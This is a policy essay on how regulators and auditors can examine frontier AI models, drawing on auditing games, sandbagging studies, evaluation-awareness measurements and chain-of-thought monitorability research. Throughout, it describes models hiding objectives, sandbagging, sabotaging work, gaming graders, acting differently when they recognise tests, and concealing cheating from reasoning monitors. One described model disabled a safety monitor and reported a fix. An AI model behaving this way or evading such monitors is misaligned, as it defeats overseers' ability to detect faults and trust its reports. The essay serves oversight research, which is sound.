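METR has none of the powers that American law gives the examiners of national banks and their agency. The examiners can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank can't choose its examiner or cancel the examination. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop them, fine it and remove executives.

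Nuclear regulation matches the phrase "employee-like access" even more closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants and requires operators to give them office space and immediate access equivalent to that of a regular employee. The operator has no say in whether to renew the arrangement, and the Commission can shut the plant down.

International nuclear inspectors have less secure access. They enter a country under an agreement with its government, and North Korea expelled them in 2009. Like METR, they can report that they have lost access, but others must decide how to respond. An AI company that ended an evaluation would, however, face far milder consequences than North Korea did.

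The comparison doesn't always favour the official examiners. Bank examiners' reports are confidential, whereas METR publishes its conclusions. Legal powers also achieve little if supervisors don't use them. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly.

Both industries also show that an industry can fund its examiners without making them depend on any one company's goodwill. American national banks and nuclear plants pay compulsory fees that cover most or all of their regulators' costs, and a bank can't reduce its fees by complaining about a severe examiner. AI companies could fund audits the same way, through a levy, with an independent body collecting the money, choosing the auditors and paying them.

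In AI, the nearest equivalent to a bank examiner would be an independent expert whom the European Commission appoints to evaluate a model. Unlike METR, such an expert would have legal powers. However, the appointment would last for a single evaluation, and the expert might know much less about the company than a team that had worked there for months. An authority could combine legal powers with close knowledge of the company by requiring the largest providers to host evaluators permanently, letting an independent body select the evaluators, and receiving their unredacted reports. The AI Act does not provide for this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have so far offered only parts of it.

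## Whether looking inside a model finds what testing misses

To match access to claims, an authority has to know what auditors can find with each kind of access. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and another team, not told what the fault is, looks for it with whatever access the rules allow. The first team can then tell the second whether it missed the fault, whereas nobody can be sure what a real audit missed.

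### Anthropic's hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran a game of this kind at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases shared by all reward models. These ranged from harmless biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to harmful ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal the reason.

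Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. This counts against relying on behaviour alone, but it doesn't show whether the successful teams needed the weights, the data or both.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents play the same game repeatedly, starting afresh each time. Human teams can't do this once they know the answer. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and often lost because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42 per cent. The agents relied particularly on a search engine for the training data and on interpretability tools.

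One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into patterns that people can try to label. It helped the agents when Bricken and colleagues built it using the model's own training data, including the invented documents, but the agents failed when the data left those documents out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worried that the tool might be little more than a complicated way of searching the training data.

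They tried a different tool, which turns activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of a set of activations, and part of a second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training then reduces the average error:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the rebuilt one. A description that leaves out important information makes the rebuilt list worse, so the descriptions become more informative as training goes on. But the formula doesn't require them to be true. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king who isn't in the passage.

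With this tool, agents could work out why the model behaved oddly without any access to the training data, either during the audit or when building the tool. This is the best evidence from the game that a model's internals alone can reveal something. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help, with or without the data.

The training data was still very useful to an agent that searched the right part of it. Agents with only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, so the new tool added nothing in that case. Agents with data from every stage did worse because they assumed that the fault came from the later stages and spent most of their time searching those.

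The tool helped agents connect the model's habits to their common cause, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. It read activations from just before the middle of the network. A version that read a later layer often mentioned individual biases but missed the reward models behind them. An auditor who looked only at the later layer could have concluded that the model had some odd biases but no more serious problem.

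### A game about sandbagging

Deliberate underperformance is harder for an auditor to detect, because a weak model and a strong one pretending to be weak may give the same answers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) at the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether a team could detect it. They gave the team five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed worse unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were honest, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple occasionally switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

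The detecting team had access to the models' weights throughout. For the first 160 person-hours it could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but not train the models. In that time it classified only one of the five models correctly, while calling all five honest would have got three right. The team was more than 90 per cent confident that each of the honest models was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two models that were sandbagging.

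Behavioural methods caused most of the errors. Cedar had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. An AI tool for analysing transcripts flagged Baobab partly because its score of 49.9 per cent on one test was suspiciously close to half. The third honest model, Yew, was a copy of a weak model that the team already knew to be harmless, with extra layers that did nothing. The team still suspected Yew because they expected a model of that size to do better.

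Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried 16 unusual instructions, including Bible verses, on the theory that a sandbagging model would improve more than an honest one. But some honest models improved more than Cedar did.

Probes for deception correctly flagged Cedar, a sandbagging model, with raised scores across many tests. But they also gave false alarms on Baobab's double negatives, and they didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors had no clean way to remove the false alarms and didn't trust the probes enough to act on their results. They cleared Cedar for deployment, even though access to its activations had produced good evidence that it was sandbagging.

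#### Training on one example

The team then had another 80 person-hours and could train copies of the models. It trained each copy repeatedly on a single correct solution that a stronger model had written for a test question. Cedar's scores jumped on several tests, and the team became 96 per cent confident that Cedar was sandbagging. It also stopped suspecting Maple.

The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because it now wrongly cleared Oak. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on one. Training on other kinds of question did not change Oak's hacking score. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single hacking example would have raised that score by about 35 percentage points.

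The method also gave false alarms. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, though it was not hiding anything. On noughts and crosses, even honest models' scores rose to nearly 100 per cent, because their opponent always made the same replies and a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

Restoring a model's performance therefore proved easier than finding out whether the model had been sandbagging. For some purposes, restoring performance is enough. An authority that wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon can train a copy on a relevant example and look at the new score, without having to explain the old one. But if officials are allowed to analyse the weights but not to train a copy, they cannot use the method that worked best in this game. The Commission's access decisions should explicitly allow fine-tuning.

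In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the team needed only transcripts to catch one of two sandbagging models, and it accused no honest ones. Those sandbagging models had learned from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, and some of their errors were obviously deliberate, so behavioural tests may well catch clumsy sandbagging. The two games together involved only ten models and one detecting team, too few to estimate an error rate.

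### AuditBench and the case for better prompts

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest experimental support for behavioural oversight. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. One copy flattered everybody, another favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked for Anthropic.

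Each behaviour appears in four models, 56 in all. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All then learned not to admit to it, by a weaker or a stronger method. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed in about 51 per cent of attempts before they were trained not to, and in about 2 per cent after the stronger method.

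An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses each time and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

The three best tools were all black-box, and raised this to between 51.6 and 58 per cent:

- **Text completion** gives the model raw text to continue, without marking it as a conversation.
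- **User sampling** has the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- **Prefilling** supplies the first few words of the model's reply.

In these versions, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of inputs and returned all the results. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary conversation. The investigator never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

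White-box tools were less useful. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training. Success fell to 22.3 per cent with one tool, which adjusted the model's activations to make it more honest. The adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those faults.

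Whether white-box tools helped the investigator depended on the behaviour, as two examples show. In one group of models that disliked AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 run out of 16 by conversation, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with a tool that describes in words what the activations contain. With prefilling, it found the behaviour in 15. For the models that flattered Anthropic's researchers, no white-box tool helped. The investigator found that behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16 with user sampling, because the models wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic and the investigator followed up the clue.

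BSA could fairly cite this as evidence that an authority can find a lot without access to the weights. But BSA would have to accept broader testing than many customers can do. In a chat window, users can't write part of the model's reply themselves or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. A provider would have to build a connection that allows this, and an authority would have to ask for it.

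The result is weaker for the models that matter most, those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On these, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than about 2 points. Nobody knows whether a dangerous fault in a future model would be more like the faults in these models or those in the easier ones.

AuditBench also has no honest models, and the investigator was not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. It therefore measures how often a tool helps find a fault but does not count false accusations, which were the main problem in the sandbagging game. The investigator was also a fairly small model that often misread good evidence. One sparse autoencoder pointed to the formatting of programming tests, which was close to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A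 more capable investigator might get more out of the same tools.

#### Saboteurs that don't hide

Behavioural testing did better in a game described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher who normally reviews Anthropic's new models had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

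Some of the evidence was easy to spot. One model, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and said it had fixed the problem. Another wrote in its reasoning trace that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor needed grey-box access to read that trace.

Working alone, the automated tester identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples from the other two, but averaging its scores over thousands of conversations hid them. An authority that receives only a provider's average scores could miss a saboteur in the same way, so it should also ask for the worst transcripts.

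These models were not trained in concealment, as the paper's title indicates. The game's results support using behavioural testing on models that misbehave openly, but they don't show what would happen with a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test.

### Switching off the suspicion of being tested

An auditor can make a test look more realistic, but can't use a prompt to remove a model's existing suspicion that it is being tested. Changing the model's activations may remove it. Anthropic has tried this on several models and described the results in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

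This work began with an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, which *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises. Anthropic found that the model became more aware of tests as its post-training went on. Researchers then looked for patterns in the activations that separated real situations from fictional ones, and weakened those patterns during the tests. The model mentioned being tested less often, and sometimes misbehaved more. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a later review on the forum LessWrong, puts the change at 0 to 8 per cent.

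A model that appeared never to misbehave would thus have misbehaved in about one test in 12. No statistical correction to the original score could have revealed this. The higher rate isn't necessarily the true one either, since the edit may have disturbed other things in the model, and Hua reports the effect only "sometimes".

Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised some tests as tests so often that the company didn't publish the full results. These tests checked whether the model would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In an explanation quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic said it did not trust the results to be "representative" of how the model would act in a real case.

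*Anthropic Published Yudkowsky's Case*, a critical newsletter article, reports that when Anthropic suppressed the same kind of signals in Claude Opus 4.6, the forms of misbehaviour that increased most were cooperating with people trying to misuse the model and following harmful instructions from the companies deploying it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their own tool to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and checked whether the tool's description of any of them referred to a test. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5 per cent of responses had such a description, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. Such descriptions also appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4 per cent), and in both the user was designing tests.

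Nobody can check these readings against what the model registered, so the researchers tested whether they moved in the right direction. Strengthening the model's internal signals of a test raised the measured rate of awareness, and weakening them lowered it. The rate also mostly fell when the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more natural, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. But on a blackmail test the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because it sampled only 50 tokens of a very long response. The figures are useful for comparing tests, but shouldn't be read as the true share of tests that a model recognises.

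#### The latest figures

The problem has grown since. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review each transcript from its automated tests. In 43 per cent of them, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected something it chose to do. The figure was 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises the system card for giving little or no information about how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

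This is a serious gap. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of all tests. If it behaves perfectly in the 43 per cent that it treats as tests, and these are otherwise like the rest, its rate in the others is

2 / 0.57 ≈ 3.5 per cent

If the awareness doesn't affect how often the model misbehaves, the rate is 2 per cent everywhere. If the model recognises precisely the tests of its most dangerous behaviour, neither figure is very informative. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the suppression experiment and publishing the rates before and after. An authority with the weights could run the experiment itself.

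Outsiders can do part of this without access to internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent after peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line changed the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. This shows that the newer model behaves much better when it is told about a test, though peralice calls the result tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task.

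Adding a line like this can reveal how strongly a model reacts to being tested, but not how it would behave if it suspected nothing, because Fable 5.2 may already have been suspicious in some of the attempts in the 34 per cent condition.

The other black-box option is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated tester real codebases, tools and standing instructions. This made its conversations harder to tell from real use, raising their realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. The models' cheating rate didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older tests, although the new ones were still often easy to spot.

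### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers planted the fault in every auditing game. Real faults usually arise when training rewards something its designers didn't intend, so a method that works in a game may not work in a real audit.

Planted faults may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, whereas a fault that developed gradually could be spread throughout the network. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their best result. A model that underperforms until it sees a password may recover after one training example, but one that underperforms for its own reasons might resist the training, or perform well during it and keep underperforming elsewhere.

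They may also be too hard. Cedar learned its deception directly and never had to work out when or how to underperform. A model that developed the habit on its own might have to plan it in its reasoning trace, where an auditor could read it. The sandbagging game most closely resembles the case of a dishonest developer who wants to fool the examiners, which an authority should worry about.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that had arisen in ordinary models without being planted, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. For each behaviour, they edited the prompt, reran the model 30 times and measured whether the behaviour changed. One model wrote a faulty function for random numbers because the names of the inputs misled it.

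They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript and one of three tools for reading activations, including a sparse autoencoder and the kind of tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had built. All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted faults, but none improved the predictions here.

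The tools usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, which the transcript already showed, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Their output gave the predictor a useful hint in some cases and was misleading by about as much in others.

This is the most damaging result for white-box inspection, because it involves the kind of fault that auditors will meet. But it is limited, because most of the behaviours were simple and anyone who can run the model can find the answer by editing the prompt. Auditors look inside a model mainly when they have no such check, for example to see whether it recognised a test. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools are worth using for that. However, they treat a claim about why a model did something as only suggestive until an experiment confirms it, and they note that Anthropic's system cards seldom compare what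 a tool found with what a reader would have found from the transcript alone.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, a naturally occurring fault that anyone testing the model could see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read its activations and found signs, well before any Russian appeared in the answer, that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when they changed the word to "champagne". The readings led them to training data that paired questions translated into English with untranslated answers.

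The activations provided a lead, changing the prompt ruled out one explanation, and the training data contained the likely cause. An outside auditor with only the activations would have had only a theory about the model. This suggests that an authority requesting activations should usually request the relevant training data and permission to run experiments at the same time.

Anthropic or researchers it supports carried out most of these experiments, often on Anthropic's own models. The company develops interpretability tools, so it has little obvious reason to publish results in which they fail, which makes the negative findings more believable. The positive findings about Claude's activations are harder for outsiders to check without the access that regulators and auditors are asking for.

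The table lists what each kind of access has added in these experiments.

| Access | What it has been shown to add | Where it failed or misled |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Found 35.5 per cent of planted behaviours in AuditBench, mainly those that appear in everyday replies | Missed behaviours that depend on who is asking, and missed Cedar's sandbagging |
| Control over the format of the input | Raised AuditBench success to between 51.6 and 58 per cent with AI-written inputs | Added almost nothing on the models that were hardest to audit |
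| Reasoning traces | Showed one overt saboteur stating its goal | No help with models such as Cedar, which had no need to plan in writing |
| Reading activations | Revealed unspoken recognition of tests, and the cause of a hidden objective without the training data | Double negatives set off deception probes, and tools gave no gain on naturally arising behaviours |
| Editing activations | Raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's measured misbehaviour from 0 to 8 per cent | An edit meant to increase honesty produced false confessions |
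| Fine-tuning a copy | Exposed Cedar, and restored the performance of both sandbagging models | Also improved an honest model by 10 points, and missed Oak without an example of the right task |
| Training data | Led agents to the invented Oxford study almost at once | Agents with more of the data searched the wrong part of it |

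## Whether written reasoning can be trusted as evidence

One saboteur in Anthropic's auditing game wrote its hidden goal in its reasoning trace, where any English reader would have noticed it. A trace is easier for an official to use than any other internal fact because it is ordinary text that a provider can copy, while weights and activations are useful only to specialists with the right software.

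A trace is also much smaller than a full record of the model's activations. A 10,000-token trace is roughly 7,500 words, which a person can read in half an hour. A model the size of Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers of about 8,000 numbers each, computes more than six billion activations while writing it.

Some reasoning traces are hard to follow. Davies and Bearman (2026) note in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that when OpenAI reported on an incident involving its agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from their traces, presumably because the originals were unclear. An authority may need the same help, and would then have to trust whoever wrote the interpretation.

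Users often get much less than the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares the controls that AI companies offer, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's interface could return the full trace, a summary or nothing, and returned nothing by default for its Fable and Mythos models. OpenAI supplied a summary and the number of hidden tokens.

Summaries may not be enough for an auditor, because a summary can omit the one incriminating sentence. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), access to GPT-5's traces raised monitors' detection rate for misconduct by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose traces METR had only in summarised form. The summarising may explain the smaller gain, but METR gives another possible reason, that monitors caught Claude very often even without its traces.

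### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict or detect misconduct. (AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies the second term to a whole AI system and counts its actions and outputs as evidence too.)

Suppose a model has to repair a program that fails a test. The model writes that it doesn't have time to fix the fault properly, so it will delete the test and report success, and then does both. An auditor repeats the task with no time limit, and the model deletes the test again. Lack of time probably wasn't the real reason, so the model's written reasoning was unfaithful. But it was still monitorable, because anyone who read it would have caught the model cheating.

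The reverse can also happen. A trace may accurately record each step in a shorthand that nobody else can follow.

An authority can use unfaithful reasoning traces to catch misconduct, as long as the misconduct shows up in them. But a person who wants to know why a model turned down their loan application needs a faithful trace, one that reflects how the model actually reached its decision, and so would a court.

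Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful, each with its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then makes up reasons for it. Researchers can plant a clue that changes the answer and see whether the model admits to using it.
- The model needs the extra calculation that writing allows, but the words have little to do with that calculation. Researchers can alter the trace and see whether the answer gets worse.
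- The model hides information in its choice or order of words. Researchers can reword the trace without changing its meaning and see whether performance drops.

If a provider reports a good score on one of these tests, an authority still has little reason to be confident about the other two.

### From planted hints to unwritten reasoning

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent.

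Both models are now well out of date. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's recent system cards still show unfaithful reasoning, although its more powerful models do better on the company's own tests. The study remains a good reason not to treat a trace as a complete account of why a model did something.

A model's failure to mention a hint it used is weaker evidence that reasoning traces fail to expose serious misconduct, because a model can copy an answer from a hint without any working but may need to write out a complicated plan. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this argument in 2025, and it became one of the main reasons for optimism about monitoring. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, from several AI companies and other organisations, called the opportunity to monitor reasoning real but possibly fragile in their 2025 position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*.

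OpenAI then tried to measure monitorability directly. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, built a set of tests and a score that combines two rates:

score = share of misconduct caught × share of innocent cases cleared

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of misconduct and clears 90 per cent of innocent cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that accuses every model catches all the misconduct but scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases. This scoring rule would have been useful in the sandbagging game, where the auditors suspected every honest model.

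OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reported that reading a model's reasoning traces could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not seem to be making traces harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI added that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their traces when told to, which suggested they would also struggle to hide their intentions.

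#### The decline in 2026

These findings were out of date before the year ended. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, its system card reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information when the model misbehaves. Astra was also much better than its predecessors at controlling its traces.

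Other companies reported smaller changes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning traces than Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but said its traces were still legible and informative. It also found that, after allowing for trace length, Argon could control its traces no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is less reassuring than it sounds because Gemini 3.1 Pro could already control its traces better than any other current model, according to Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Cheng notes that nobody had known this because the test didn't exist when the model came out.

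In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI measured what a model can do without a reasoning trace and how well it can control the trace it writes. Both are easier to track than monitorability itself. Models with lower perplexity after pre-training (those that predicted text more accurately) did better without a trace. Some changes in architecture also improved performance without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

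A provider can make traces less informative without meaning to hide anything, just by building a better model. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) proposes that every leading company publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. An authority could use those figures as an early warning before the company finishes training its next model.

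The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December. The Chinese news site ifeng gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no figures on how often models do this without instructions. It also found that recent models evade some kinds of monitoring more often than earlier ones did.

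The jump from 6 minutes to 40 weakens the argument from Emmons and colleagues, because models may no longer need a written plan for some misconduct that once required one. Traces are still useful, since agents often work for hours on tasks far beyond what any model can do without writing out its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring worthwhile and says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. OpenAI says that a monitor reading its agents' traces would probably have caught the attack on Hugging Face if it had been running.

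An incriminating reasoning trace is much better evidence than a clean one. If a model writes that it will delete a test and then deletes it, the regulator or auditor has both a stated plan and a matching action. If the trace contains nothing suspicious, the model may have behaved well, or it may have done the suspicious part of the work without writing it down.

### How training can clean a trace without changing the model

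A provider may be tempted to use its monitor as a teacher. During reinforcement learning, it could subtract points whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the trace:

reward = task score − penalty if the trace looks bad

Suppose honest work succeeds 30 per cent of the time, for an average reward of 0.3. Cheating always gets a task score of 1, but a model that mentions the cheating in its written reasoning receives a penalty of 0.8, which leaves a reward of 0.2. Training then favours honest work. But if the model ever cheats without mentioning it, it receives the full 1, and training will favour silent cheating from then on.

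In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed that GPT-4o could read a stronger model's written reasoning and catch it cheating on coding tasks. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward in training. A little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved models, but with too much of it, the models kept cheating and stopped writing about it. Mowshowitz concludes in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that a company should never train on the method it uses to detect misbehavior in its model.

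Cheng quotes figures that Google DeepMind has since published in its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. They come from a retrospective study of a small training run, not part of any released model, in which training had put pressure on the traces. Signs of reward hacking, or gaming the grader, rose by 26 per cent in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking fell by 61 per cent in its traces. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its traces rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent at the end. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the traces, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

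An auditor who relied on the traces would have been misled. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and the model mentioned about 89 of them. If hacks rose in line with the signs of them, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would mention about 80. The auditor would report a 10 per cent fall in hacking when it had risen by about a quarter.

#### Accidents and indirect pressure

Providers can also train against a model's written reasoning by mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that several such errors at Anthropic could give a misleading picture of how its current models behave, and that later models might pick up the same behavior if they are trained on the affected reasoning traces. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on traces for the claims in its risk report, which limits the damage. OpenAI has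 made similar mistakes. It found no clear loss of monitorability in the models involved, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Training can put pressure on a model's reasoning traces even when the grader never sees them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several causes of lost monitorability, including that the same model writes both the trace and the answer. If training teaches the model to sound harmless in its answers, it may start to sound harmless in its traces too. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results on ordinary reinforcement learning as inconsistent.

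Training can also make written reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for writing traces that were informative about the models' answers, without using a monitor or telling the models which answers were bad. Monitorability improved in all three models they tested, whose traces had been damaged by earlier training. It is unknown whether the method would work as well on a leading company's largest models.

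#### What to ask for along with the traces

Two models can produce equally clean traces, one because it behaves well and the other because training punished it for admitting things. An auditor can't tell them apart by reading. Anyone with a right to see traces should therefore also be able to find out:

- whether any grader, human or automated, saw the traces during training, and for how much of it;
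- whether the provider rewarded traces for being short, polite or tidy;
- whether the model learned from the traces of an earlier model, and how that one was trained;
- whether its architecture lets it do more calculation for each token it writes;
- how it scored on faithfulness and monitorability before and after post-training.

Astra made the question about architecture urgent. According to press reports, it is a "looped transformer", though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Such a model can run text through the same layers several times before producing a token, and so do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Davies and Bearman want qualified outsiders to be able to check such details, since a model may still write long reasoning traces after it has stopped depending on them.

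Providers will resist some of these requests. Davies and Bearman left training details out of the five indicators they want companies to publish, because they consider these details highly sensitive commercially and often impossible to verify from outside. That is sensible for a public report, but an authority has legal powers, and an embedded evaluator may already have the training records. Either could also test an early checkpoint. If the early version often admitted to cheating and the final version never does, the auditor should compare how often each actually cheats.

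### Why providers keep traces private

Providers' main commercial worry is that rivals will use reasoning traces to copy their models, because a model learns more from training on step-by-step solutions than on answers alone. Providers also worry that a trace may contain dangerous details that the model leaves out of its answer, such as part of a recipe for a weapon.

Some developers doubt that hiding the traces achieves much. *Raw chain-of-thought information disclosure vulnerability*, a post on Google's developer forum, complained that Google had replaced Gemini's raw traces with summaries even though the model could still be tricked into revealing them. It argued that the change only hurt honest developers. But secrecy may still be useful even if one model leaks, because a rival needs a great many traces to train on and a provider can watch for customers who try to collect them.

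Neither reason applies strongly to a small group of auditors. Davies and Bearman would limit access to qualified third parties, such as governments, embedded evaluators and accredited researchers, under clear terms. METR has already read raw traces from four companies on this basis. Google DeepMind says it may grant access to raw traces where this is proportionate to a specific purpose, such as finding the limits of a model's abilities.

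Without such access, outsiders also have to trust a provider's monitorability scores. OpenAI has released much of its test suite (Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), but outsiders still need the traces to check a score for reading them. Davies and Bearman compared what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish. They found that all three fully report how much traces help a monitor, but only partly report on legibility, faithfulness, detection and outside access, and that the companies define the measures differently.

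Providers have another reason for hiding reasoning traces, which sounds self-serving but has some merit. When OpenAI hid the traces of o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it said it wanted to avoid training them on company policy or user preferences so that they would remain useful for monitoring, and it did not want users to see the unfiltered result. If every customer could read the raw traces, some would post rude, biased or alarming passages online. The company would then be under pressure to train those passages away, and would be less able to notice when the model was planning something worse.

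This justifies hiding raw traces from the public, but it is a poor reason to hide them from auditors, who can agree not to publish embarrassing passages that are irrelevant to safety.

### Whether a legal right would spoil the traces

Officials could create the same kind of pressure as customers, but stronger, because they can impose fines. A provider that expected the Commission to read its traces might train the model to write acceptable ones, or choose an architecture that leaves less to read.

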